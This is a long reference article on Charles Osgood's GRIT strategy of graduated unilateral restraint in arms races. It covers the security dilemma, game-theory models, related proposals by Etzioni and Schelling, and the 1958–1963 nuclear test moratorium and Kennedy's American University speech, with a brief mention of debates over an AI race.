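# Graduated unilateral restraint and reciprocation as a route out of arms races

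## Why rivals race when both would rather stop

Graduated unilateral restraint is a strategy for slowing or ending an arms race without first negotiating a treaty. One side takes a limited step back, such as suspending a series of weapons tests, announces what it has done, and invites its rival to respond with a step of its own. The first side goes further if the rival responds, and if not, it can stop there, having given up little. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the idea between 1959 and 1962 under the name GRIT, short for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". American and Soviet leaders later took steps of this general kind over nuclear testing, biological weapons and nuclear arsenals, with very uneven results. Unilateral restraint has since been debated for artificial intelligence, where opponents of a pause argue that a country that holds back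 will only hand the lead to another.

Whether such a step can work depends a good deal on why the two sides are racing in the first place.

### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe from each other can still end up arming against each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives what has become the standard explanation, which is that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but governments seldom have so harmless an option. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, and a navy of that size could also raid a rival's coast or cut off its trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that German superiority at sea would expose Britain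 to conquest, while British superiority would not expose Germany to the same danger. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but he pointed out that the British often overlooked their own ability to seize German colonies and shipping in any quarrel.

The problem is harder to escape because no higher authority can enforce states' promises, and because leaders and their aims change. Jervis (2001) pointed out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a government sure of its rival's good intentions today has to consider that the rival may turn aggressive later, and cannot guarantee its own future conduct either.

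A British army memorandum from 1903, which Jervis reprinted in his 1978 article, illustrates this reasoning. W. G. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared three cases. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off than before, but at least no worse off. He concluded that, on balance, building was to Britain's advantage. He did not mention a fourth case, in which neither country built.

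### Fear or ambition

Two opposing interpretations of a race like this lead to opposite advice. Jervis compared them in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* lay out the contrast.

On the spiral reading, fear drives both sides. Each side thinks its own weapons are plainly defensive and assumes its rival knows this. When the rival objects or arms in response, the first side sees unprovoked malice and applies more pressure. This makes the rival more frightened and hostile, and two states with only minor differences can end up in a confrontation. Secretary of State Dean Acheson showed this thinking in 1949, when he told the American Senate that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that logic, a Soviet objection to NATO could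 only be proof of Soviet guilt. If the spiral reading is right, reassurance works better than threats, and restraint by one side may break the cycle.

In the deterrence reading, the rival wants more than it admits, and the mistake is to concede. The rival concludes that its threats worked and that further threats will bring more concessions, so it raises its demands. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes its warnings and may push on into a war that neither expected. The usual example is British policy towards Hitler in the 1930s. The British believed that Germany had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the outbreak of the First World War, and they treated an aggressor as though it were a nervous defender of the existing order.

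Neither reading holds for all rivals, and the MIT notes give several tests for choosing between them. Concessions are more dangerous when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, when its demands are illegitimate, when it is strong enough to think it frightened the other side into yielding, and when the concession adds to its power to take more. The last test matters most for restraint in an arms race, because weapons and technology often add to that power. However, some aggressive states sincerely believe they are the injured party, and conciliation may be safer with them.

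A government usually cannot tell from its rival's conduct whether the rival is arming from hope of gain or from fear of loss, because either motive can produce the same build-up. As Jervis observed in his study of the Cold War, if behaviour alone revealed the motive, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one and try to get out of it. Soviet insiders left evidence of both motives. In 1946 the diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that the Soviet Union would meet Western concessions with further demands. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran to side with the United States and Britain, which is close to a textbook description of a spiral. But Khrushchev did not say whether Moscow would have settled for less influence over its neighbours, so it is hard to say what Western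 reassurance could have achieved.

States can misread each other even without prejudice or wishful thinking. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled an arms race between states that do not know each other's aims, and found that a build-up gives a rational observer grounds for greater fear. Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but no arrangement can make both feel safe at once. If each side needs the larger army to feel safe, good will on both sides does not solve the problem, and unilateral restraint can do little to help.

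### Two games with one set of payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference between the two readings exact. Suppose that two powers each decide whether to hold back or to race. In arbitrary units, each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A power that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Suppose also that there are two types of power, which differ only in what they get by racing while the other holds back. A trustworthy power gets 3, less than it would get if both held back. An exploiter gets 5.

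| What the side does | Payoff if the rival restrains itself | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy side restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Trustworthy side races | 3 | 2 |
| Exploiter restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Exploiter races | 5 | 2 |

Two exploiters are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 points instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4. No announcement of good intentions can change this in a single encounter. If the same two powers expect to meet repeatedly, even an exploiter can do better by holding back, because a single betrayal gains it 1 point once but may lose it 2 points in every later round if the rival then races for good.

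Two trustworthy powers are in an assurance game, which Jervis called the stag hunt after a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each likes venison best, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. A hunter who doubts the rest will therefore chase a rabbit himself. In the table, each power does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the powers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

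The difficulty is that neither power can see which type it faces. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which each side knows its own type but not its rival's, and in which "trust" has a precise meaning: the probability that the rival is trustworthy. Call it *p*, and assume for the moment that a trustworthy rival will restrain itself and an exploiter will race. A trustworthy side can then expect:

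- from restraint, 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*;
- from racing, 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or when *p* is at least 2/3. A power that puts the chance at 60 per cent can expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If its rival is just as trustworthy and doubtful, it races too, and each then thinks the other's racing confirms its fears.

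In practice a government needs more confidence in its rival than this, because a trustworthy rival may itself be too suspicious to hold back. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that its rival is trustworthy, and 80 per cent sure that a trustworthy rival would dare to show restraint. The chance that the rival holds back is then 64 per cent, just short of what is needed. Suspicion therefore reinforces itself in the stag hunt, because a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him.

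The two-thirds threshold depends on how much a side loses by trusting an exploiter (here 2, the difference between 2 and 0) relative to how much it gains by trusting a trustworthy rival (here 1, the difference between 4 and 3). If restraint in the face of a racing rival brought 1 point instead of 0, the threshold would drop to one half. The same calculation for a single round also gives one half with the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use to set out Kydd's model.

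Jervis thought the fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and many of his examples concern how much a state would lose if exploited. A state that can survive a broken promise can wait to see what the other does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the American margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters believed catastrophe would be all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. They disagreed largely about how bad the 0 in the table would be. Inspection helps by giving early warning. Breaking one large exchange into many small ones also helps, since each side can check at every stage what the other has done and loses little if the other has cheated.

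A unilateral step is meant to change one or both of these quantities. It can raise *p* by giving the rival evidence about the side that took the step and prompting a response that gives that side evidence about the rival. It can also reduce what a side loses if its *p* was too high. A step that risks only a tenth of the stakes loses 0.2 points against an exploiter instead of 2. By itself, such a step is no better a bet than the full one, because the possible gain shrinks in the same proportion. It is useful because the first side can learn from it before risking more.

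Scholars disagree about how much a state can learn about a rival's intentions. Offensive realists in international relations hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst, which amounts to acting as if *p* were close to zero. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to imitate. A very small concession may fail that test, since an exploiter could copy it at little loss and wait for a larger gain.

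Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, on the assumption that governments value their lead over a rival more than absolute safety, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as an assurance game, because the technology would endanger whoever built it. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the game depends on how costly governments think a loss of control would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner stands to gain. For some values of these, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

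### What counts as a unilateral initiative

A unilateral initiative is a step of restraint that one side takes without a prior agreement that the other will do the same. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses a similar definition that also covers steps by groups of states. The step may be a declaration or a physical act, temporary or permanent. The side that takes it often hopes the other will reciprocate, but does not make its first move conditional on that.

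People often confuse graduated restraint with unilateral disarmament, which means giving up a whole class of weapons, or all of them, whatever the rival does. A government that disarms completely stakes its security on its judgment of the rival, while one that suspends testing for six months keeps its arsenal and can resume testing. The two policies can overlap, since a government may abandon one kind of weapon entirely while keeping others that protect it just as well.

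In a negotiated treaty, both sides accept obligations together in an agreed text, often with agreed means of checking, so neither has to move first. An informal parallel understanding has no binding text, but private talks or a tacit bargain give each government grounds to expect that the other will act alongside it. The line between such an understanding and a unilateral initiative is not sharp. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to raise an initiative privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as a publicity stunt, and that conversation can easily turn into a bargain.

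The main attraction of acting alone is speed. A government can decide on a measure and carry it out without waiting for negotiators, which matters when a danger is urgent or relations are too bad for talks. It can also fit the measure to its own circumstances. Rivals with very different forces may find it hard to agree on what equal cuts would look like, but in a series of parallel steps each can give up what it can spare. Some initiatives benefit the government that takes them anyway, for example by saving money, and Bidgood and Revill note that even these can improve relations.

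A government that restrains itself unilaterally has no promise that its rival will reciprocate. The rival may simply take the advantage, or dismiss the offer as propaganda, as governments have done several times. There is usually no agreed verification either, so the rival has to rely on its own satellites and other monitoring, although the restrained side can choose to show evidence of what it has done, which specialists call "demonstrative verification". The government can also end its restraint as quickly as it began. A sudden reversal may leave relations worse than before, especially if the rival has meanwhile made cuts that it cannot easily undo.

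## Osgood's proposal for graduated steps, 1959–1962

Charles Osgood (1916–1991) taught psychology and communications at the University of Illinois. Other psychologists knew him mainly for the semantic differential, which measures what a word means to people by asking them to rate it on scales such as good to bad or strong to weak. In the late 1950s he began to use his work on attitudes to analyze the Cold War and the arms race.

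Osgood developed his proposal over about three years. He began with a long journal article, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), and named the strategy in a report for his institute at Illinois, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960). *Cognitive Dynamics in the Conduct of Human Affairs* (1960) explained the psychology behind it to students of public opinion. He published the full version as a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, in 1962.

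Osgood wanted to avoid both of the outcomes in that title. He thought the arms race was likely to end in nuclear war, but he was not a pacifist, and the title of his 1959 article shows that he regarded communism as an opponent. Other advocates of unilateral action went much further. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, included an essay by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm in favour of unilateral disarmament. The Harvard Crimson's *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament* reproduced part of a 1960 working paper that rejected deterrence and suggested destroying thermonuclear weapons. In his book *The Arms Debate*, Robert Levine sorted the participants into schools and put Osgood in a more moderate one. According to a November 1963 summary in The New York Review of Books, this school wanted the United States to keep some nuclear weapons for the time being while taking initiatives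 that would lead to negotiated disarmament.

### Why each side sees an enemy

In October 1961 Osgood explained his thinking to Tocsin, a Harvard student disarmament group. According to the student newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he said that every move in the Cold War produced a matching military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". Each hostile act made the side responsible look more like a bogeyman to the other, and the other side's response had the same effect. In that atmosphere, he said, disarmament negotiations seemed futile.

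Osgood thought that ordinary habits of mind made arms races worse. People like their opinions to fit together. Someone who is sure that the Soviet Union is bad will find it uncomfortable to believe that it has done something good, and can escape the discomfort by deciding that the good deed was a trick. People see a foreign base as protection if their own country builds it and as a threat if the enemy does. Osgood called this kind of reasoning, which aims at emotional consistency, "psycho-logic". Kydd later showed that an arms race can reinforce itself even between perfectly rational states.

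In 1955 he and Percy Tannenbaum had proposed a formula for how such attitudes change. Suppose that a person rates two things on a scale from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), and then learns that one of them supports the other. According to the theory, both ratings move to a single point in between, and the more extreme rating moves less. If the ratings are *a* and *b*, they meet at:

(|*a*| × *a* + |*b*| × *b*) / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

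Suppose an American rates the Soviet government at −3 and a halt to missile tests at +1, then reads that the Soviet government has halted its tests. The formula moves both ratings to (−9 + 1)/4, or −2. The Soviet government has gained one point, but the test halt has lost three and now looks suspicious. If the Soviet government then takes two more steps in other fields, each of which the American would otherwise rate at +1, its rating rises to −1 and then to 0. Osgood and Tannenbaum also included a correction for disbelief, which makes the changes smaller. The numbers are only an illustration, but they help to explain why Osgood expected little from a single friendly act and more from a long series.

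Fear adds to the problem. Osgood argued that people under prolonged tension fall back on familiar responses and consider fewer alternatives, so leaders find it hardest to think of a way out when they most need one. He compared the two powers to two men standing on opposite sides of a seesaw. If one steps outwards, the other must do the same to keep the balance, and each step is more dangerous the further out they go. But they can return to the middle if one takes a small step inwards and the other follows.

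Osgood believed that the two sides' quickness to copy each other's threats was a reason for hope, because they might copy conciliatory moves as well. At Harvard he cited an example from early 1961, when the Soviet Union released the surviving airmen of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and President Kennedy repeated that American U-2 spy flights had stopped. Osgood said that each country's image in the other's editorials then changed markedly. This is weak evidence, since newspapers can soften their tone without any change in military plans.

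### The rules and the reasons for them

Osgood told the students that a unilateral initiative should be peaceful in itself and offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". The United States might, for example, withdraw from some foreign bases or make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first. He hoped that a series of such acts would become "an arms race in reverse". An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes this phrase and several of his rules.

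A government that follows GRIT keeps enough nuclear weapons, secure against surprise attack, to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker. Most strategists valued such a force because it deterred attack. Osgood thought it also allowed a government to take small risks, since a misjudgment about one test pause would not leave the country defenceless. The government also needs enough conventional strength, because otherwise a rival could seize a strip of territory and leave the government to choose between nuclear war and giving in.

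Each step must carry only a small risk but still be large enough to matter. In his early papers, Osgood asked for steps that put the country taking them at a clear but not crippling military disadvantage. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* describes him as wanting steps small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large enough to convince the adversary that a real change was under way.

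Later steps grow only if the rival reciprocates, because its response is the first side's best evidence of its intentions.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in place and in kind, covering science, culture, trade and law as well as weapons. Repeated concessions on missile tests alone could add up to a serious weakness even if each was minor. Variety also helps a rival that wants to respond but has little to concede in the field where the first side moved. The rival should not be able to predict where or when the next step will come until the first side announces it, so that the rival has less time to prepare to exploit it.

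The government should announce each step publicly before carrying it out and describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without an explanation, the rival might attribute a pause in testing to a technical fault or a tight budget. Publicity also lets allies and neutral countries see the offer and press for a response. Osgood warned that if the government was not sincere, friends and enemies would soon notice and treat its initiatives accordingly.

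The government then takes the announced step on schedule, whatever the rival has said in the meantime. If it waited for a promise first, it would be back in a negotiation, and the rival could delay the step by bargaining. Osgood also wanted the rival to see deeds, because he thought words alone would lead to misunderstanding.

Each announcement invites the rival to reciprocate but does not demand it. GRIT, Osgood wrote, "is more like courtship than marriage, more like a conversation than a prayer". A demand would turn the offer into an ultimatum, which the rival's leaders might refuse so as not to seem to yield to pressure. An invitation also leaves them free to choose a response that suits their own forces and politics.

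Each step should be as easy as possible for the rival to verify, since it will discount anything it cannot see. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling showed why information matters with the example of two sides that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. They can settle at a modest level if both know the true numbers, but if they have to guess, each may keep building to be on the safe side. Schelling also pointed out that evidence about a missile force can help an enemy target it, which limits what a government can safely show.

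The series should continue for a considerable time even if the rival stays silent or tensions rise elsewhere. A suspicious government will probably dismiss the first step as propaganda, and its members need time to argue over what the later steps mean. In this respect GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the rival's last move, under which a single refusal would end the concessions.

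A government that persists with the programme still responds to exploitation. If the rival uses the period of restraint to take territory or gain some other advantage, the government resists firmly enough to restore the earlier position, without widening the conflict, and then returns to its programme. The rival learns that aggression will gain it nothing, while the offer to reduce tension remains open.

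Osgood later revised the list. Sarah Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, notes that he set out ten criteria in a 1980 article and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first in case its rival defects. He had served on a social science advisory board at the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971.

### An invented sequence

An invented example shows how the rules work together. Two rivals, North and South, both have secure nuclear forces and are racing to build better missiles. In January the president of North announces a new policy of reducing tension. From 1 March, North will suspend flight tests of its latest missile for six months. Southern radar can confirm the suspension, and the president invites South to take some step of its own. North also plans two further steps and will announce each a few weeks ahead. In May it will open several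 research stations to southern scientists, and in July it will withdraw one of the six bomber squadrons it keeps near the border.

South may respond to the first step by suspending its own missile tests or by doing something different, such as withdrawing artillery from the border. North then opens the research stations in May as planned. In July it can take a larger risk than it first intended, perhaps by withdrawing three squadrons and extending the test pause. If South continues to respond, the two governments may eventually find it easier to negotiate a treaty.

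If South says nothing, North still keeps its tests suspended for the full six months, opens the research stations and withdraws the single squadron, but not the other two. By the end of the summer it has given up a little military advantage and can review the policy. Osgood's rules do not say exactly how many unanswered steps are enough, so this is a matter of judgment.

The last possibility is that South encroaches, for example by sending troops to occupy a disputed island in April. North uses conventional forces to restore the previous position, publicly explains why, and does not attack anywhere else. It still opens the research stations in May. It might replace the withdrawal of bombers with a step that weakens the border less, since the rules allow it to change fields. If South had instead exploited the test pause to rush ahead with its own missile, North could resume testing to remove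 that advantage and continue with its other steps.

### Two related proposals

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, proposed a similar strategy, which he called gradualism, in *The Hard Way to Peace* (1962). It begins with symbolic gestures, made without requiring anything in return, that carry almost no military risk and are meant to improve communication and reduce hostility. Real cuts in weapons come later, and each side makes them only if the other does too. Etzioni hoped this process would lead to a freeze on new weapons and then to negotiated disarmament. He later studied Kennedy's 1963 initiative as a test of his theory.

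Gradualism is safer than GRIT at the start, because a government loses almost nothing if its rival ignores a friendly speech. But a hostile government can make friendly speeches too, so such a speech is a poor example of what Kydd called a costly signal. A symbolic gesture may still help to change hostile images if those are the main thing keeping the race going. But if each side mainly fears the other's weapons, it will want to see changes to the weapons themselves.

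Schelling came to favor reciprocal restraint for different reasons. He wanted to make war less likely, and he did not assume that fewer weapons would always achieve this. Missile submarines, for example, might make both sides safer, because they were hard to destroy in a surprise attack and so their owner had less need to fire quickly in a crisis. He also did not think that cooperation required the two sides to like or trust each other. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war, and he suspected that they would reach an understanding more easily if they openly admitted their distrust. He recalled that ancient despots who hated each other had kept the peace by exchanging hostages.

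He suggested that arms control might take the form of "a proposal embodied in unilateral action", which one side would continue only as long as the other did something comparable. He thought some such restraint already existed. American and Soviet bombers seemed to observe certain lines on their patrols, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. The two governments were also refraining from nuclear tests without a formal agreement.

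Schelling's restraint continues only while the rival matches it. Under GRIT, Osgood would have a government keep taking small steps for a time without a response, because he wanted to change how the rival saw that government and expected this to be slow. A government following Schelling's approach gives less away, but it may stop before a suspicious rival has had time to reconsider.

They also disagreed about whether the restraints should vary. Schelling argued that limits must be simple and obvious when two sides communicate through their actions. He thought a complete halt to nuclear testing was more likely to last than a selective one, because each side could recognise it and tell whether the other was keeping to it. He doubted that governments would manage to match different but supposedly equivalent restraints. In the invented case, North might not realise that South had moved its artillery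 in response to the missile test pause, or might think the move worth much less than the pause. Osgood's public announcements would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Early objections

Many of Osgood's critics doubted that the American public would accept such a policy. He had contributed an essay to *The Liberal Papers* (1962), a collection that grew out of a study group of Democratic congressmen. Time's *Throwing the Book* reported that Senator Everett Dirksen said the collection could be renamed "Our American Munich", and that the Republican Party's chairman called it a "surrender plan" and told state officials to make it a major issue in the coming congressional elections. Several congressmen hurried to deny any connection with it. Dirksen mainly attacked proposals about China, Germany and NATO, but the episode shows how easily opponents could present conciliation as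 surrender.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), added that many factory workers' jobs depended on military production. He was arguing mostly against the political scientist Mulford Sibley, who expected the labour movement to support disarmament once political leaders adopted it. Horowitz thought that initiatives might instead frighten these workers, who had been among the most warlike groups in the country.

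Part of Osgood's answer to public fear was the design of GRIT, which let a president who followed it truthfully say that the country kept its nuclear deterrent and could defend itself against a conventional attack. Osgood also complained to his Harvard audience that the government spent far less on thinking up initiatives than on paying experts to speculate about how they would fail. Neither point does much to reassure workers who expect to lose their jobs if the initiatives succeed.

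Horowitz also doubted that rational gestures could have much effect on a conflict that had become so irrational. Osgood's own theory started from that irrationality, but he thought repeated deeds could gradually reduce it. Horowitz wanted the two powers first to reach practical agreements and ease disputes such as those over Berlin and Cuba, after which he thought unilateral initiatives would be more feasible. Osgood thought the initiatives should come first, since they were supposed to create the conditions in which governments could agree.

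Another common objection was that an adversary would accept concessions and give nothing in return. GRIT limits the damage by keeping the first steps small and withholding larger ones from a rival that does not respond. It works less well against a rival willing to wait for a larger concession. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, who points out that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival that has been reliable so far will remain so when the stakes and the temptation are greater.

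The payoffs in the earlier example are measured against a race already under way. Full mutual restraint gains each side 2 points. If one side races while the other holds back, the racing side gains 3 and the other loses 2. Suppose North plans three steps that put 10, 20 and 40 per cent of these stakes at risk, and increases the size only if South matches the previous step.

| What South does | South's gain | North's gain or loss |
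|---|---|---|
| Races throughout, so every step stays at 10 per cent | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Matches all three steps | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Matches two steps, then races during the largest | 1.8 | −0.2 |

If South is an exploiter, it does best by matching the first two steps and cheating on the last. North would then see two encouraging responses but end up slightly worse off than if it had never begun. As in any repeated game, South has less reason to cheat if it expects many more steps.

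Osgood's rules also leave open how large a step should be. "Small in risk" and "large enough to convince" are sensible limits, but no theory of the time could turn them into a number of bombers or a length of test pause. Schelling's essay suggests that even experts would find this difficult. They might disagree about whether a particular weapon made war more or less likely, and a new invention could soon change the answer. A satellite that gave warning of an attack one year might help an attacker find targets the next. Osgood proposed starting with small steps and letting the rival's response guide the size of the next one. That requires interpreting the response, which is hardest when the two sides are most suspicious of each other.

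## The test moratorium of 1958–1961 and Kennedy's initiative of 1963

When Osgood began writing about unilateral steps in 1959, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. Their moratorium lasted almost three years, and when it ended, many American officials were convinced that the Soviet Union had tricked them. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced a narrower halt, limited to tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union kept to the same limit, and within two months the three governments had turned it into a treaty.

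### The halt of 1958

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. One American explosion in the Pacific in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests against testing spread around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower saw an advantage in stopping, and told his advisers in 1954 that a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, wanted to continue testing, and they prevailed for four years.

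The Soviet government was the first to stop, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests unilaterally. State Department analysts thought Moscow probably wanted an easy way to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons, and that a ban might help it refuse to give them to China. The announcement still put pressure on the United States. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked a group of advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Stopping tests also seemed to carry only a modest risk, because a scientific panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year.

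Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could police a ban, so scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. All three governments hurried through more tests in September and October, so the Soviet halt lasted only about six months and ended before the joint one began. Because Eisenhower made his offer conditional, the moratorium was closer to an informal parallel understanding than to a unilateral initiative.

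The moratorium covered underground tests, and nobody could reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. In January 1959 American officials announced that, based on data from their latest tests, the problem was much worse than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet delegates called this a diversion, and Dulles admitted in private that it would look to them like "a breach of faith". The Soviets were right to doubt the figures, although the error was an honest mistake and not an excuse for backing out. Air Force analysts had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that the error took several years to emerge.

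American physicists also worked out that a country might muffle a test by setting it off in an enormous cavity. A ten-kiloton explosion would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, which a review panel thought impractical, though it accepted the theory. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests appeared impossible to control. His negotiators asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three.

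Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced that the American commitment would end on 31 December. The United States would then be "free to resume" testing, but would give notice first. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, had already called for new tests, perhaps underground. The Soviet government had declared in 1959 that it would not test again unless the Western powers did. From the start of 1960 the halt therefore rested on two separate declarations with different terms. Negotiators came close to a partial treaty that spring, but Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and hope of settling the remaining points at a summit in Paris was lost.

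### The Soviet resumption

Kennedy took office in January 1961 with little enthusiasm for new tests. He also could not tell whether the Soviets were already cheating. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told him in April that catching a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". That summer, a panel of scientists reported that there was no urgent need to resume testing and that the United States would keep some technological lead for a while without it. But the crisis over West Berlin was getting worse, and in early August Kennedy told the National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon." He hesitated mainly because of the likely reaction at the United Nations.

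The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also under pressure from his military. On 31 August his government announced it would resume testing, and it broke the moratorium the next day. Kennedy followed with underground tests in mid-September but waited until the spring of 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Between them the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Americans felt deceived largely because of the timing. Their negotiator, Arthur Dean, had presented a new proposal in Geneva only days earlier, and the Soviet government tested a day after announcing its intention, so it must have been preparing while its diplomats talked. Dean later accused the Soviet Union of breaking its pledges. The chemist and peace campaigner Pauling (1962) disputed the accusation in *Letter from Linus Pauling to Ambassador Arthur H. Dean*. There was no treaty to break. The United States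 had declared itself free to test 20 months before, and France, a NATO member outside the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960, which gave Khrushchev a pretext under his own government's terms. Kennedy had also ordered preparations for testing. Even so, Reagan's officials were still citing 1961 as a grievance when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in the 1980s.

The Soviet Union gained a head start of more than half a year in atmospheric testing. If the scientists' summer report was right, the United States could tolerate this. Osgood thought a country with a secure deterrent should be willing to risk a loss of roughly that size. The political damage was harder to repair, because any president who now proposed another halt had to explain why the Soviets would not use it to prepare in secret again.

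### Khrushchev's letter and the dispute over inspections

Khrushchev made the next approach on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when he wrote to Kennedy that it was time "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests" (American University, *JFK's AU Speech*). He was prepared to accept two or three inspections a year and unmanned earthquake sensors at three sites in the Soviet Union.

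Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed the principle but pointed out a misunderstanding about the numbers. Khrushchev believed Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that the United States might accept two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy considered this a large concession, since the United States had previously insisted on twelve to twenty, and he had hoped the Soviets would make a similar move. Khrushchev replied on 7 January that he considered inspections unnecessary and had agreed to a few only for the sake of a treaty. He called this "a serious step in your direction".

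Each man had moved, and each was waiting for the other to respond. Although they were bargaining only over the number of inspections, they could not agree on what counted as an equivalent concession, which supports Schelling's doubts about matching unlike restraints. Kennedy was willing to go down to six inspections or even five, according to Burr and Montford, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position", so by his account the secrecy that made him look like a cheat to the Americans was meant to hide how little he had.

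### The speech of 10 June 1963

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept trying, and in April they were exchanging drafts of letters to Khrushchev, according to the State Department's *April 1963*, a list of diplomatic papers. By early June the three governments had arranged high-level talks in Moscow.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace activist, had meanwhile urged Kennedy to give a speech that would change the setting for the negotiations. Cousins prepared a draft, and the speechwriter Ted Sorensen worked from it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech* explains that the two kept the Pentagon and the State Department in the dark until the last moment, in case officials tried to stop it. (Here "the two" were Kennedy and Sorensen.)

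In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced the Moscow talks. To show good faith, he said that the United States did not propose to hold nuclear tests in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume." The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech gives the full wording.

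Kennedy promised only to refrain from atmospheric tests and said nothing about giving up underground ones, though people often describe this as a halt to nuclear testing. The last American series in the atmosphere had ended the previous autumn, so he was promising not to start again. He also kept open the option of testing. The State Department's *June 1963*, another list of papers, includes the decisions of a meeting on 18 June about test preparations, among them atmospheric tests overseas and improvements at Johnston Island, a test site in the Pacific.

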